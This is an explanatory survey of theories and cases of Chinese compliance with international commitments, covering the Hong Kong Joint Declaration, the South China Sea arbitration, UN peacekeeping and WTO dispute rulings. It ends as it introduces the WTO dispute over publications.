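# Explanations of When China Keeps or Breaks International Commitments

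## What counts as keeping a commitment, and what needs explaining

In the two decades after 1949, the People's Republic of China had few dealings with international law, which its officials criticised as a protection for colonial powers, and it had no seat at the United Nations until 1971. After the economic reforms of 1978, it joined more than 300 multilateral treaties and 130 international organisations, according to Williams (2020), *International Law with Chinese Characteristics*, a survey for the Brookings Institution. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about how faithfully Beijing keeps these commitments and its many looser ones. The answer matters to governments that want Chinese promises on trade, territory, emissions or, more recently, the risks of artificial intelligence.

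### The forms a promise can take

A commitment is any undertaking by a state to other states about its future conduct. The most formal kind is a treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its title, and requires each party to perform it in good faith. A state that signs a treaty usually takes on the full obligations only after ratification. When it ratifies, the state can often attach reservations that exclude parts of the treaty, such as a clause that would send disputes to arbitration. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on freedoms such as speech and assembly, but had not ratified it as of 2020.

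Governments make many promises that are less formal than treaties. Two leaders can issue a joint statement, as when Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised in February 2022 to safeguard an international system with the UN at its core. Two governments can reach an understanding that neither expects to enforce in court, such as the 2015 agreement between China and the United States to abstain from state-sponsored theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. A government can also make a pledge on its own. Xi did this in a 2020 speech when he announced that China would be carbon neutral before 2060. The least formal promise is a spoken assurance that a leader gives in a meeting or at a press conference. There may be no agreed text, so the two sides can later disagree even about the words.

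A single agreement can combine these forms. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, and many of its provisions are legally binding, but each country sets its own emissions target and meeting it is voluntary. Formal promises can also be vague. NATO members have a binding obligation to "maintain and develop" their capacity to resist attack, which almost any defence budget could satisfy, whereas anyone can check a unilateral pledge that includes a date and a number.

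### Compliance, implementation and effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches what the commitment requires, whatever the reason for it. Implementation is putting the commitment into practice by passing laws, writing regulations, setting up agencies and enforcing the rules. Effectiveness has several definitions. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) prefers a modest one, the degree to which a rule brings about desired changes in behaviour.

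Whaling shows that compliance, implementation and effects on behaviour can differ widely. For most of the history of the international whaling treaties, governments set the total catch at roughly what the industry wanted to take anyway. They therefore had almost nothing to implement and, on paper, complied almost perfectly, though evidence later emerged that Soviet officials had falsified their catch data. The treaties changed almost nobody's behaviour, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. A rule can also change behaviour when compliance is poor. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet limits still seem to hold speeds down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a rule that drivers be reasonable, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months.

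China treats commercial and human rights treaties differently in its domestic law. A treaty generally takes effect inside China only through specific national legislation. China wrote many commercial treaties into domestic law, and its courts began to apply them in disputes between private parties. It also ratified a number of human rights treaties, but not in a way that would let courts use them to constrain the state. Williams interprets this as a functional approach, in which China adopts international law domestically where it helps growth or other interests without threatening the Communist Party's authority.

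So the fact that China complied with a commitment is weak evidence of why it did. Raustiala's remedy is the counterfactual, a best guess at what the state would have done without the commitment. That guess is hard to make well, and many arguments about China, including the one over its climate targets, depend on which guess is used.

### A mixed record

The outcomes below follow Williams's account and are as they stood in October 2020.

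| Commitment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings against China | Generally complied, at times superficially |
| Market reforms linked to WTO entry in 2001 | Broad reforms, many of which later stalled |
| 2016 arbitration award on the South China Sea | Open rejection |
| 1984 Joint Declaration with Britain on Hong Kong | Beijing called it expired and imposed a security law |
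| Human rights conventions that China ratified | Severe abuses in Xinjiang, which Beijing denied |
| Paris target: emissions to peak by 2030 | On course, some analysts said, without extra effort |
| Carbon neutrality before 2060 | Too early to judge |
| 2015 understanding with the US on commercial cybertheft | Chinese hacking continued to expand |

China's record looks like selective compliance, meaning that a state keeps some commitments and not others in a pattern that one can explain. Its compliance varies even within the WTO, where it carried out most rulings against it but many of the reforms it promised stalled. The arbitration award and the hacking are further evidence against a general claim that China keeps its word. In the Hong Kong case, the dispute is partly over whether the promise is still in force.

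Adding up the rows to get a rate of compliance would not help much. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, asked how anyone would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They were discussing the lawyer Louis Henkin's often-repeated remark that nearly all nations observe nearly all of their obligations nearly all of the time. As far as they knew, nobody had ever supplied evidence for it, and they thought the opposite claim, that states keep their word only when it suits them, was equally impossible to prove.

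The Chinese government says it honours its obligations. Officials call the country a "staunch defender and builder" of the international rule of law, and they generally respond to challenges by arguing that China's conduct is lawful or becoming so. In the South China Sea dispute, Beijing argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. It has also argued that the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong lapsed with the 1997 handover, but Williams finds no basis for this claim in the law of treaties. Xi regularly warns other countries against double standards and selective use of the rules.

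Whether China has kept its commitments is disputed outside Beijing too. Ku (2023), in *The Rise of China, the United States, and the Limits of International Law*, regards the Chinese conception of international law as a narrow but reasonable reading of the UN Charter that conflicts with certain American policies. China also chooses which commitments to enter. According to the European Parliament's *China's compliance with selected fields of international law* (2021), it has taken care to avoid commitments on national security, sovereignty and human rights, and has often used reservations to exclude arbitration.

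### Two general views of why states comply

That habit of choosing matters a great deal in the main theoretical dispute about compliance, which concerns states in general.

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with their obligations. They consider this assumption plausible and useful for making treaties work better, but do not claim to have proved it. Reassessing whether each obligation is still worthwhile takes officials' scarce time, so bureaucracies follow the existing rule unless someone makes a strong case against it. A treaty has usually been through years of bargaining within and then between governments, so it probably already reflects the parties' interests. Officials also feel some duty to obey the law, and they know that breaking an explicit promise provokes a much harsher reaction than the same act would without one.

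If that is right, most breaches need some explanation other than a calculated decision to cheat, and Chayes and Chayes offer three. Treaty language is often ambiguous, sometimes because the negotiators could agree only on wording that each side could read its own way. Governments may also lack the capacity to deliver. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to change the behaviour of power stations and motorists, which takes scientists, inspectors and money. Finally, the economic and social changes that regulatory treaties aim at take time. Chayes and Chayes treat all three as legal defences, so if a state pleads one in good faith and the other parties accept it, there has strictly been no violation. Political scientists call this the managerial view because it treats breaches as problems to be managed through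 clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

Chayes and Chayes accept that some violations are deliberate, and that a government may sign a human rights treaty to appease critics with little intention of carrying it out. They also describe how a state can test the limits of an ambiguous rule. The Soviet Union placed some early-warning radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, although its missile-defence treaty with the United States required them to be on the country's periphery. The United States did not react. The Soviet Union built its next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier silence had contributed to the choice of site.

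Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but argued that this may mean only that the parties promised little. Governments choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect to violate continually. The paper compares this to a school board member who has cut the music budget. She hears about as many mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district as at fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

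What the school board member needs is a measure of difficulty, and for treaties Downs and colleagues propose depth, the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their argument that depth calls for enforcement runs through a model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs. Suppose that a government gains *g* in the period when it cheats. The other side then withdraws its cooperation for *T* periods, and in each of them the cheat loses *L*, the benefit that the treaty used to bring. If a benefit one period away is worth a fraction δ of the same benefit today, cheating does not pay as long as

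g ≤ δL + δ²L + … + δᵀL

Deeper cuts in tariffs raise the temptation *g* faster than they raise the benefit *L*, so a deeper treaty needs a longer punishment to sustain it. In a worked example by Downs and colleagues, tariffs without a treaty are 100% and δ is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives with a punishment of two periods. Even a punishment that never ends, under which the cheat loses 19 times *L*, cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the general result supports their enforcement view that shallow agreements need little enforcement and deep ones need a credible threat of punishment. They concede that any measure of depth is crude, because it rests on an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty.

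Each view helps explain part of China's record. Ambiguity and limited capacity could account for some of the shortfall in WTO reforms, since the rules fit badly with an economy where state and private firms are hard to tell apart. They explain much less about the South China Sea. China had the means to accept the award, and under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it has ratified, the tribunal's decision binds even a party that stays away from the hearings. The enforcement view fits the climate record well if China's energy policies were already going to deliver the 2030 target, because keeping the pledge would then have required little extra effort. The enforcement view fits the South China Sea case less well, because a government that chooses its commitments carefully should not have exposed itself to compulsory arbitration in a dispute over territory and waters that it was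 unwilling to lose. Presumably Beijing misjudged the risk when it ratified the convention, or what it stood to lose grew afterwards.

Both views also come from work on regulatory treaties, most of them multilateral. They may not apply unchanged to joint statements and speeches, which often have no precise wording to interpret and no agreed procedure for complaints.

### Five explanations

Raustiala sorts theories of state behaviour into three broad families, which focus on incentives, norms that states absorb, and domestic politics. Explanations of China's conduct draw on all three, and five of them do most of the explaining. These five overlap, and one outcome can fit several.

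If interests explain compliance, China should keep promises that leave its core interests alone and reinterpret or reject those that touch them. "Core interests" is the government's own term for matters it says it will not bargain over, such as sovereignty, territory and Party rule. If legal form explains compliance, precise and ratified obligations, especially those a court or panel can judge, should hold better than political statements. If power does, compliance should depend on whether the other side can detect and punish a breach, and should weaken as China grows stronger relative to its partner. If reputation does, China should comply when governments whose trust or respect it wants are watching, and take more liberties when few of them would notice or mind. Explanations based on domestic politics, such as the one in Weiss and Wallace (2021), *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the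 Future of the Liberal International Order*, predict that Beijing will resist on issues its leaders see as bearing on their survival in power and deliver unevenly where domestic groups disagree.

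## Core interests and peripheral issues

The claim that China keeps its promises until they touch its core interests assumes that its leaders rank their interests. According to the South China Morning Post's *Decoding the deliberate ambiguity of China's expanding core interests*, Beijing sorts its national interests roughly into core, important and secondary. On secondary interests, leaders can weigh what they give up by keeping a promise against the trade or goodwill they gain. Official doctrine rules out such trade-offs on core interests, a position Xi restated in January 2013.

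If this is right, China could keep a commitment for decades and then break it because events have changed what it must give up to keep it. Even a heavy penalty should not prevent the breach if a core interest is at stake. Testing this requires knowing which interests are core.

### How the official list grew

Until the 1990s, Chinese official media used the phrase "core interests" only for the interests of other countries. Swaine's *China's Assertive Behavior* traces its later use through Foreign Ministry records and newspaper archives. Officials first applied it to China's own foreign relations in January 2003, when Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan told US Secretary of State Colin Powell that Taiwan was among China's core interests. They added sovereignty and territorial integrity in 2004, and in 2006 they added national security, Tibet and the fight against separatists in Xinjiang. The *People's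 Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published one article mentioning China's core interests in a foreign-policy context in 2001 and 325 in 2010. Swaine thinks the most likely trigger was Beijing's fear that Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, was moving towards formal independence.

Dai Bingguo, the senior official responsible for foreign policy, defined China's core interests in general terms at talks with the United States in July 2009. In China Digital Times's translation, he put China's "fundamental system and state security" first, sovereignty and territorial integrity second, and the stable development of the economy and society third. *China's Peaceful Development* (2011), published by the State Council, China's cabinet, gives a longer list: state sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, national reunification, the constitutional political system together with social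 stability, and the "basic safeguards" for sustainable economic and social development. In November 2024 Xi gave US President Joe Biden four "red lines": Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development.

These headings could cover almost anything a government does, but officials have publicly named only a few specific issues as core interests. Swaine found that, up to early 2011, they had named only Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. The *New York Times* reported in 2010 that Chinese officials had privately told two American visitors that the South China Sea was a core interest. Swaine found no public Chinese statement saying so, and knowledgeable US officials told him that the Chinese side had asked for understanding of its position without using the term.

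In April 2013, Japanese media reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman had said the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu, were of course a core interest. In the ministry's transcript, she said only that the issue "touches on" core interests. Campbell, Meick and colleagues (2013), in *China's "Core Interests" and the East China Sea*, a staff paper for a US congressional commission, explain that vagueness suits Beijing because denying that the islands are a core interest would expose it to criticism at home for weakness, while confirming it could lead rival claimants to harden their positions.

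One contributor to ChinaFile's *Does Promoting “Core Interests” Do China More Harm Than Good?* argued that Beijing expands its core interests by redefining the concept, as Dai did in 2009, rather than by listing new places. The new definition left Chinese scholars and officials a lot of room for interpretation. In *Securing China’s core interests*, Zeng, Xiao and Breslin (2015) found that only 23.1% of 108 Chinese academic articles on the subject from 2008 to 2013 clearly defined the term. Some authors held that all of China's core interests lie within its borders, while another included energy from the Middle East because China's growth depends on it. Officials also have a motive to stretch the term, since an agency whose work counts as core can hope for more money and power. People in the forestry sector, for example, promoted a project for turning farmland back into forest as a core national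 interest. China’s Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that the white paper defined core interests "in clear-cut terms", but Zeng and colleagues conclude that the boundary is "movable and porous", which makes Chinese diplomacy hard to predict.

### Hong Kong

Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong in December 1984. Britain agreed to hand over the territory on 1 July 1997, and China set out the policies it would follow there. Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy "except in foreign and defence affairs", including its own legislature and independent courts with the power of final judgment. Its own government would be responsible for public order. Residents would keep their freedoms of speech, the press and assembly, and these policies would stay unchanged for 50 years. In a separate paragraph, both governments agreed to implement what they had declared.

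China then wrote the policies into the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document. Article 23 required Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession and subversion. The Hong Kong government tried in 2003 but withdrew its bill after about half a million people marched against it. Beijing did not impose such laws itself. It argued with the city's democrats over elections for years, but Hong Kong kept courts and newspapers unlike any on the mainland.

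Chinese officials changed how they described the Joint Declaration before they changed policy toward Hong Kong. On 30 June 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lu Kang, called it a historical document that no longer had any practical significance and did not bind the central government. The next day Xi said in Hong Kong that any attempt to endanger China's sovereignty and security or to challenge the central government's power would cross a red line. In 2019, huge protests began against a bill that would have allowed extradition to the mainland. Protesters went on to demand democratic elections, and a minority called for independence.

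On 30 June 2020 the Standing Committee of China's legislature enacted a national security law for Hong Kong, without a vote in the city's own legislature. The law covers secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. It gave mainland security officers an office in the city, allowed mainland courts to take over some cases, and let Hong Kong's chief executive choose which judges hear security trials. Williams describes the offences as vaguely defined and notes that the authorities claimed power to enforce them outside Hong Kong.

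Britain's foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, told Parliament the next day that the law was a clear and serious breach of the Joint Declaration. He argued that it overrode Hong Kong's legislative autonomy and judicial independence and threatened freedoms the treaty protects. In March 2021, after Beijing ordered an overhaul of Hong Kong's elections, Britain declared China in ongoing non-compliance with the treaty.

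Chinese officials answered that national security is the central government's responsibility in every country, and that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the legislation that Article 23 required. They said that the policies in the Joint Declaration were China's own statement of intent, not a promise to Britain. They also said that Britain's rights under the document ended with the handover, so Britain had no standing to complain.

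The argument from national security is the strongest of these. The Joint Declaration does not mention national security by name, and a government could plausibly treat secession as a matter of defence. But the treaty leaves public order to Hong Kong, and it is hard to see how trials for slogans and speeches fall under defence. The claim that China promised Britain nothing has some basis in the wording, because China alone "declares" the policies, but in one paragraph both governments agree to implement them. The argument that the treaty has lapsed is the weakest, since a promise about the 50 years after 1997 could hardly expire in 1997.

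The case fits the claim about core interests well. China tolerated Hong Kong's autonomy, including the failure of the 2003 bill, while this did only modest harm to its interests. It overrode the promise after a mass movement had challenged its authority in the city. But China had also become far more powerful relative to Britain since 1984, so the timing alone does not show whether interests or power explains the change.

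### The South China Sea award

China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. In 2006 it used a clause in the convention to opt out of compulsory rulings on sea boundaries, historic titles and military activities. Beijing therefore had some reason to believe it had kept its South China Sea claims away from judges, which helps explain why a government wary of arbitration stayed in a treaty that provides for it.

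The Philippines drafted its 2013 case to avoid those exclusions. It asked the tribunal to rule on what the convention allowed China to claim and whether particular Chinese actions were lawful, but not on who owned any island or where a boundary ran. China refused to take part, even in the stage that decided whether the tribunal had jurisdiction.

The five arbitrators gave their final award in July 2016. They first ruled on the nine-dash line, which China draws around most of the South China Sea on its maps. They held that any historic rights China had to the fish and oil in other states' exclusive economic zones ended when it ratified the convention. These zones extend up to 200 nautical miles from a coast and give the coastal state the resources within them. The arbitrators read the exclusion for historic titles as covering claims to own the sea but not claims to its resources.

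They then considered which maritime zones each feature could generate. An island that can sustain human habitation or economic life of its own generates an exclusive economic zone. A rock generates only a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles, and a reef that is under water at high tide normally generates nothing. The tribunal found that no feature in the Spratly Islands, which several states claim, could generate an exclusive economic zone. China therefore had no zone there that could overlap with the Philippine one, so there was no boundary to draw and the exclusion for boundary disputes did not apply.

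The tribunal therefore found that Mischief Reef, where China had built an artificial island, lay in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, and that China had violated Philippine rights by building there. At Scarborough Shoal, it left ownership open but found that fishermen from both countries had traditional fishing rights and that China had unlawfully kept Filipinos out. It declined to rule on a standoff around a Philippine navy ship at Second Thomas Shoal because it considered the standoff a military matter.

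Beijing objected to the tribunal's jurisdiction, arguing that the whole case was really about sovereignty and boundaries. It published white papers and lobbied other governments to support this reading. Williams takes these efforts as a sign that it did not want to look like a lawbreaker. *Selective application* (2026), an article on the Philippine news site INQUIRER.net, reported in March that China still called the award invalid and said it would accept no claim based on it.

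China's conduct changed slightly for a while. In October 2016, Filipino boats returned to the waters around Scarborough Shoal, though the Chinese coast guard kept them out of the lagoon. This partly matched what the tribunal required, but it came just after the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had set the award aside and visited Beijing. It looks more like a reward for Duterte than obedience to the tribunal, and China never presented it as compliance.

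China's later conduct, however, has shifted very little on the tribunal's central findings. It has kept its base on Mischief Reef. In 2024, after the Philippines passed a law that included Scarborough Shoal in its maritime zones, China announced baselines around the shoal, the legal lines from which it measures its own waters there. It calls Philippine supply missions to the ship at Second Thomas Shoal illegal, although the tribunal placed the shoal in the Philippine zone. *Selective application* lists blocking manoeuvres, water cannon and military-grade lasers among the tactics that Manila attributes to Chinese vessels.

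This case fits the claim less neatly than Hong Kong does. Officials had avoided naming the South China Sea as a core interest, and only 3.7% of the articles that Zeng and colleagues read did so. A professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, even argued that the disputes there did not threaten China's territorial integrity. According to Swaine, Beijing treated Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang as internal affairs and would not discuss them, but it was willing to negotiate over the South China Sea with each rival claimant separately. In 2013 it refused to let outsiders decide those disputes.

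### UN peacekeeping

China lost little by giving up its old position on peacekeeping. When the People's Republic took over China's UN seat in 1971, it regarded peacekeeping missions as great-power interference in other countries. For ten years it would neither vote on them nor help pay for them. It began to vote in favour in 1981, sent its first military observers in 1990 and sent engineers to Cambodia in 1992. By 2011, according to the PRC State Council, it had sent about 21,000 people on 30 missions, more than any other permanent member of the Security Council. In 2015 Xi promised the UN a standby force of 8,000 troops, and China registered a force of that size in 2017.

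To join these missions, China had to soften its principle of non-interference, which is close to its idea of sovereignty. But the missions were in other countries, usually with the host government's consent, and none affected Chinese territory or Party rule. China also benefited, since its army gained experience abroad and its diplomats could point to the record. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, this was a shallow commitment, so China's compliance is weak evidence about whether it keeps difficult ones.

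The exceptions are more informative. In January 1997 China vetoed a plan to send 155 military observers to Guatemala, which recognised Taiwan, and lifted its objection ten days later after talks with the Guatemalans. In February 1999 it vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Macedonia, weeks after Macedonia had established relations with Taiwan. China's official reason was that the mission had done its work, but few other governments believed it. Both vetoes were lawful, so neither breached a commitment. But the missions cost China very little, and the host countries' ties with Taiwan set them apart from the missions that China supported. Officials only began to describe Taiwan as a core interest years later, but anyone who followed Chinese diplomacy could already have predicted trouble.

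### Identifying a core interest before the breach

The claim that China breaks promises when a core interest is at stake is easiest to apply to Taiwan. For most other issues, it risks becoming circular, because the broken promise may be the only evidence that a core interest was at stake. To avoid this, an analyst has to fix the list of core interests before looking at the outcome. Official statements offer a narrow list of named issues and a list of broad categories, but neither works well.

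| Commitment | Named as core beforehand? | Under the 2011 headings? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Declaration on Hong Kong | Not on Swaine's list, though officials had called sovereignty there non-negotiable | Yes: sovereignty, security, political system | Overridden |
| 2016 South China Sea award | No | Yes: sovereignty, territorial integrity | Rejected |
| 2015 understanding on commercial cybertheft | No | Arguably: development | Hacking continued |
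| WTO rulings against China | No | Arguably: development | Generally carried out |
| Xi's 2015 peacekeeping pledge | No | No | Kept |

Someone relying on the narrow list would have expected China to keep all five commitments, but it broke three. The broad list does better on Hong Kong and the South China Sea, but only because it covers so much. Its success on the other cases depends on how an analyst interprets "arguably". The claim can't be proved wrong if the analyst can decide afterwards that stolen trade secrets served development and that the WTO rulings did not threaten it.

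North Korea raises the same difficulty. Mao (2019), in *China and International Normative Order*, judged that China complied fully with the climate principle that richer countries should do more, partially with UN sanctions on North Korea, and not at all with international adjudication in the South China Sea. Partial compliance does not establish that Korea is a semi-core interest. Ku counts Korea among China's core interests, along with the East and South China Seas, but only two of the 108 articles studied by Zeng and colleagues included the peninsula.

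Mao argues instead that international norms are often deliberately vague, and that China tends to accept a norm in principle while disputing how it applies to the case at hand. How China sees its obligations then depends on how its leaders understand the country's place in the world. This accurately describes the South China Sea arguments, but it does not fully replace an explanation based on interests. The climate principle is also vague, yet China had no need to contest it because the usual reading already favoured developing countries.

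Evidence from before a dispute can make the claim about core interests testable. China's 2006 opt-out, for example, set out in a legal text which questions Beijing would not leave to judges, seven years before the Philippine case. Xi's 2017 warning about Hong Kong described the kind of conduct he would not accept, three years before the security law. Past bargaining is also useful evidence. According to the State Council's white paper, China has settled boundary questions with 12 of its land neighbours, and such settlements usually require concessions. Territorial integrity is therefore open to negotiation in some places, even though it is on the general list of core interests.

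How often officials use the phrase is a poorer guide, because they also use it to win concessions. In November 2009 Beijing persuaded Washington to include respect for "each other's core interests" in a joint statement. Swaine found that Beijing then repeatedly cited the text when demanding an end to arms sales to Taiwan and to presidential meetings with the Dalai Lama. The phrase was missing from the next joint statement, in 2011. A government that uses a label this way has reason to apply it generously, but it can also have reason to withhold it, as with the South China Sea. Weiss and Wallace avoid the label and look instead at an issue's bearing on the leaders' survival in power, which they call centrality.

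Even with better evidence, the claim would explain rejections more convincingly than compliance. China has failed to keep some commitments on matters few people would call vital, such as its stalled market reforms. Breaches on peripheral issues need another explanation, such as weak enforcement or resistance from the officials and companies that would have to change.

### Technology and the right to development

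Swaine noted that officials seldom mentioned Dai's third item, economic and social development, in connection with core interests in the period after the 2009 speech. Development has become more important as the United States has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips. Xi told Biden in November 2023 that holding back China's technology would deprive its people of their right to development, and a year later he included that right among his four red lines.

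Technology has also become a higher priority in domestic planning. The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 places technological self-reliance at the centre of economic strategy, according to the Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting*. Business Standard's *Beyond AI* reported in September 2026 that the plan aims for breakthroughs across the whole chain of production in fields such as integrated circuits and basic software, and for research spending to grow by at least 7% a year. The government may still trade these priorities against other goals, but it would not take much to redefine them as core interests. The 2011 white paper already counts the "basic safeguards" of development among China's core interests, and an official could fit chips or AI under that phrase as easily as one scholar fitted Middle Eastern oil.

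If Beijing took that step, the claim would imply that China would resist any commitment that capped what Chinese companies could build or opened their work to foreign inspectors. It would imply much less about a promise to share information on accidents. But Xi's red line on development names no particular technology or act, so an outsider could not tell from it alone which limits on technology China would refuse. By contrast, his warning over Hong Kong described fairly clearly what he would not tolerate.

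## Binding law and political statements

China carried out most of the WTO rulings against it, but many of the market reforms it promised when it joined stalled. Both sets of obligations came with membership, and neither involved territory or Party rule. One visible difference is that WTO panels had ruled on specific measures, while nobody had ruled on most of the reforms. If legal form explains compliance, differences like this should affect it on any subject.

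### Obligation, precision and delegation

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) describes agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a state is legally bound. Precision is how exactly the wording specifies what the state must do. Delegation is how far the parties let a third party, such as a court or panel, interpret and apply the rules. An agreement that is strong on all three is hard law, and one that is weaker on any of them is softer.

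Commitments can vary independently in legal force, precision and court oversight. Xi's carbon neutrality pledge sets a date but creates no clear legal duty. The Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a binding treaty with fairly detailed provisions, but it does not provide for a court to hear complaints.

Legal obligation, precise wording and delegation should each make a promise harder to break. A legal obligation gives the injured state lawful grounds to respond. Precise wording leaves less room for convenient readings. Delegation means the accused state no longer decides whether it broke the rule. Messingschlager adds in *Selective Legalism and China's Ordercraft* that a verdict makes it easier for other governments to act together, because they do not have to agree first on who was at fault.

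Governments nevertheless make many informal agreements. Charles Lipson, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), explains that these are quicker to conclude, avoid ratification, attract less attention and are easier to change when circumstances change. A government that signs a treaty gives up some of that freedom, which signals that it is serious about its commitment.

The effect of legal form is difficult to test because states may put their firmest intentions into treaties and their doubtful ones into communiqués. Treaties would then have the better record even if legal form itself had no effect. The most useful cases are those in which the obligation stays the same but another part of the legal arrangement changes. WTO disputes provide some, because the same rule binds a member before and after a panel applies it.

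### Treaties in Chinese courts

A country can delegate treaty enforcement to its own courts as well as to international bodies, but Chinese courts seldom have the means to enforce treaties against their government.

Clarke, in *China's Legal System and the WTO*, written soon after China joined, describes two accepted ways in which a treaty can take effect in Chinese law. The legislature can restate the obligation in a Chinese statute, as it did for diplomatic immunities in 1986, or a Chinese law can instruct courts to apply the treaty directly, as the civil procedure law did for cases involving foreigners. Some Chinese scholars argued that treaties could also bind courts without such an instruction, but Clarke knew of no case in which a court had set aside Chinese law because of a treaty alone. In two supposed examples, the parties to a shipping dispute had written into their contract an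 international convention that China had never joined.

Clarke found it hard to imagine Chinese judges preferring a WTO agreement to a clear Chinese regulation. They tended to follow State Council regulations even when these conflicted with statutes passed by the legislature, although the constitution ranks statutes higher. The Supreme People's Court has since issued rules on treaties, in force from January 2024, but these cover civil and commercial cases involving foreign parties and give companies little help against the state.

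The United States takes much the same position on the WTO. Under its implementing law, federal law prevails over any conflicting WTO agreement. Pressure on both countries to comply therefore has to come mainly from outside their courts.

### How a WTO ruling takes effect

Shaffer and Gao, in their study of how China built up its trade-law expertise, point out that binding international dispute settlement was new to the country when it joined the WTO. The obligations were also unusually detailed, and Chan's *China and the WTO* (2003) puts the legal documents at about 900 pages.

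A WTO member that objects to another member's trade measure must first ask for consultations. If these fail, it can ask for a panel, usually of three experts, to decide whether the measure breaks WTO rules. Until 2019 either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body. The members adopt the final report unless every one of them, including the winner, opposes it, so the loser cannot block it.

Once the members adopt the report, the losing government must bring its measure into line with the rules. It chooses how to do this and gets a "reasonable period", normally no more than 15 months. If the complainant considers the change inadequate, it can go back to a panel under Article 21.5 of the dispute rules. A government that still hasn't complied can offer compensation, such as better access for other goods. If the two sides don't agree on compensation, the WTO can authorise the complainant to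 retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the trade it is losing. Arbitrators set the amount if the two sides dispute it.

WTO remedies are not retroactive, so a government that breaks a rule, spends three years in litigation and then complies on time faces no penalty for those three years. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases because the United States has refused to approve new judges, and a losing government can now block a ruling by appealing it. China has done this at least once, after a panel upheld American safeguards on solar products. But it has also joined the European Union and others in an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals and issue binding decisions.

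### The record on adverse rulings

Lester (2019) points out in *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?* that critics who say China cheats at the WTO often conflate two questions: how China responds when another member brings a complaint, and whether it follows WTO rules when nobody has complained. The figures favourable to China all concern complaints.

*Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (Bacchus, Lester and Zhu, 2018) reviews every WTO complaint against China from 2004 to 2018. The 41 complaints covered 27 matters, since several governments can complain about the same measure. China took some step towards opening its market in 21 of the 22 matters that had ended, and the complainant had not pursued the other. This is a low bar, and in several cases the complainant disputed whether China had done enough. China complied with some rulings only after a second complaint under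 Article 21.5. But it had not simply ignored any ruling, whereas the United States had not complied with a ruling on cotton subsidies and the EU still banned hormone-treated beef after losing a case over the ban.

*China's Implementation of the Rulings of the World Trade Organization* (Zhou, 2021) examines every dispute in which China was the defendant during its first 17 years as a member. Zhou's later chapter, *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, extends the count to October 2021. By then China had faced 47 complaints on 34 matters, of which 27 were complete, 15 by settlement and 12 after a ruling. For each one, Zhou compared the measure that other governments had challenged with what China did about it. He found one major failure, over the right to import films, and considers China's record better than those of the other main users of the system.

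The economist Yu Yongding goes further in Caixin Global's *Why China Hasn’t Broken WTO Rules*, quoting a Chinese trade scholar who said that China had carried out every ruling "without exception". The film case contradicts this. The comparison with the United States and the EU also needs some care because they have faced more complaints than China, and many American measures can change only through an act of Congress, while Chinese ministries can often rewrite the rules themselves.

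Webster (2013), in *Paper Compliance*, accepts that China's formal record is strong but thinks it misleading. He argues that China left inconsistent regulations in place after several rulings, and that its political and legal systems allow officials to depart from a new rule even after the text has changed. He calls this paper compliance. Webster and Zhou disagree partly because Zhou mostly asks whether China removed or amended the measure at issue, while Webster asks whether conduct changed, which is much harder to see from abroad. Zhou acknowledges this difficulty, noting that China formally ended most restrictions on who may import cultural goods but that it is unclear whether officials decide applications by the published criteria.

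China's record is weakest on anti-dumping duties, the extra tariffs that a country charges on imports it considers unfairly cheap, and on similar duties against subsidised goods. Six of the 12 matters that went to a ruling involved such duties. China usually responds by opening a new investigation, during which the duties stay in force. Its duties on American chicken began in 2010 and lasted until February 2018, weeks after a second panel had ruled against them. Such duties normally expire after five years unless a review extends them, so the American exporters gained very little from winning. Zhou lists several similar cases and adds that the United States and the EU exploit the same weakness.

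The figures also leave out measures that governments could not easily challenge. In 2020, for example, Chinese officials reportedly told state-owned importers informally to stop buying Australian coal, so there was no published rule for a panel to examine.

### One dispute from ruling to replacement

The WTO dispute over publications and audiovisual products is a hard test of compliance because it involved censorship. When China joined the WTO, it promised to open the right to import most goods, but it allowed only state-designated companies to import foreign books, recordings and films. Chinese officials regarded this state monopoly as essential to controlling content. The United States filed a complaint in 2007.

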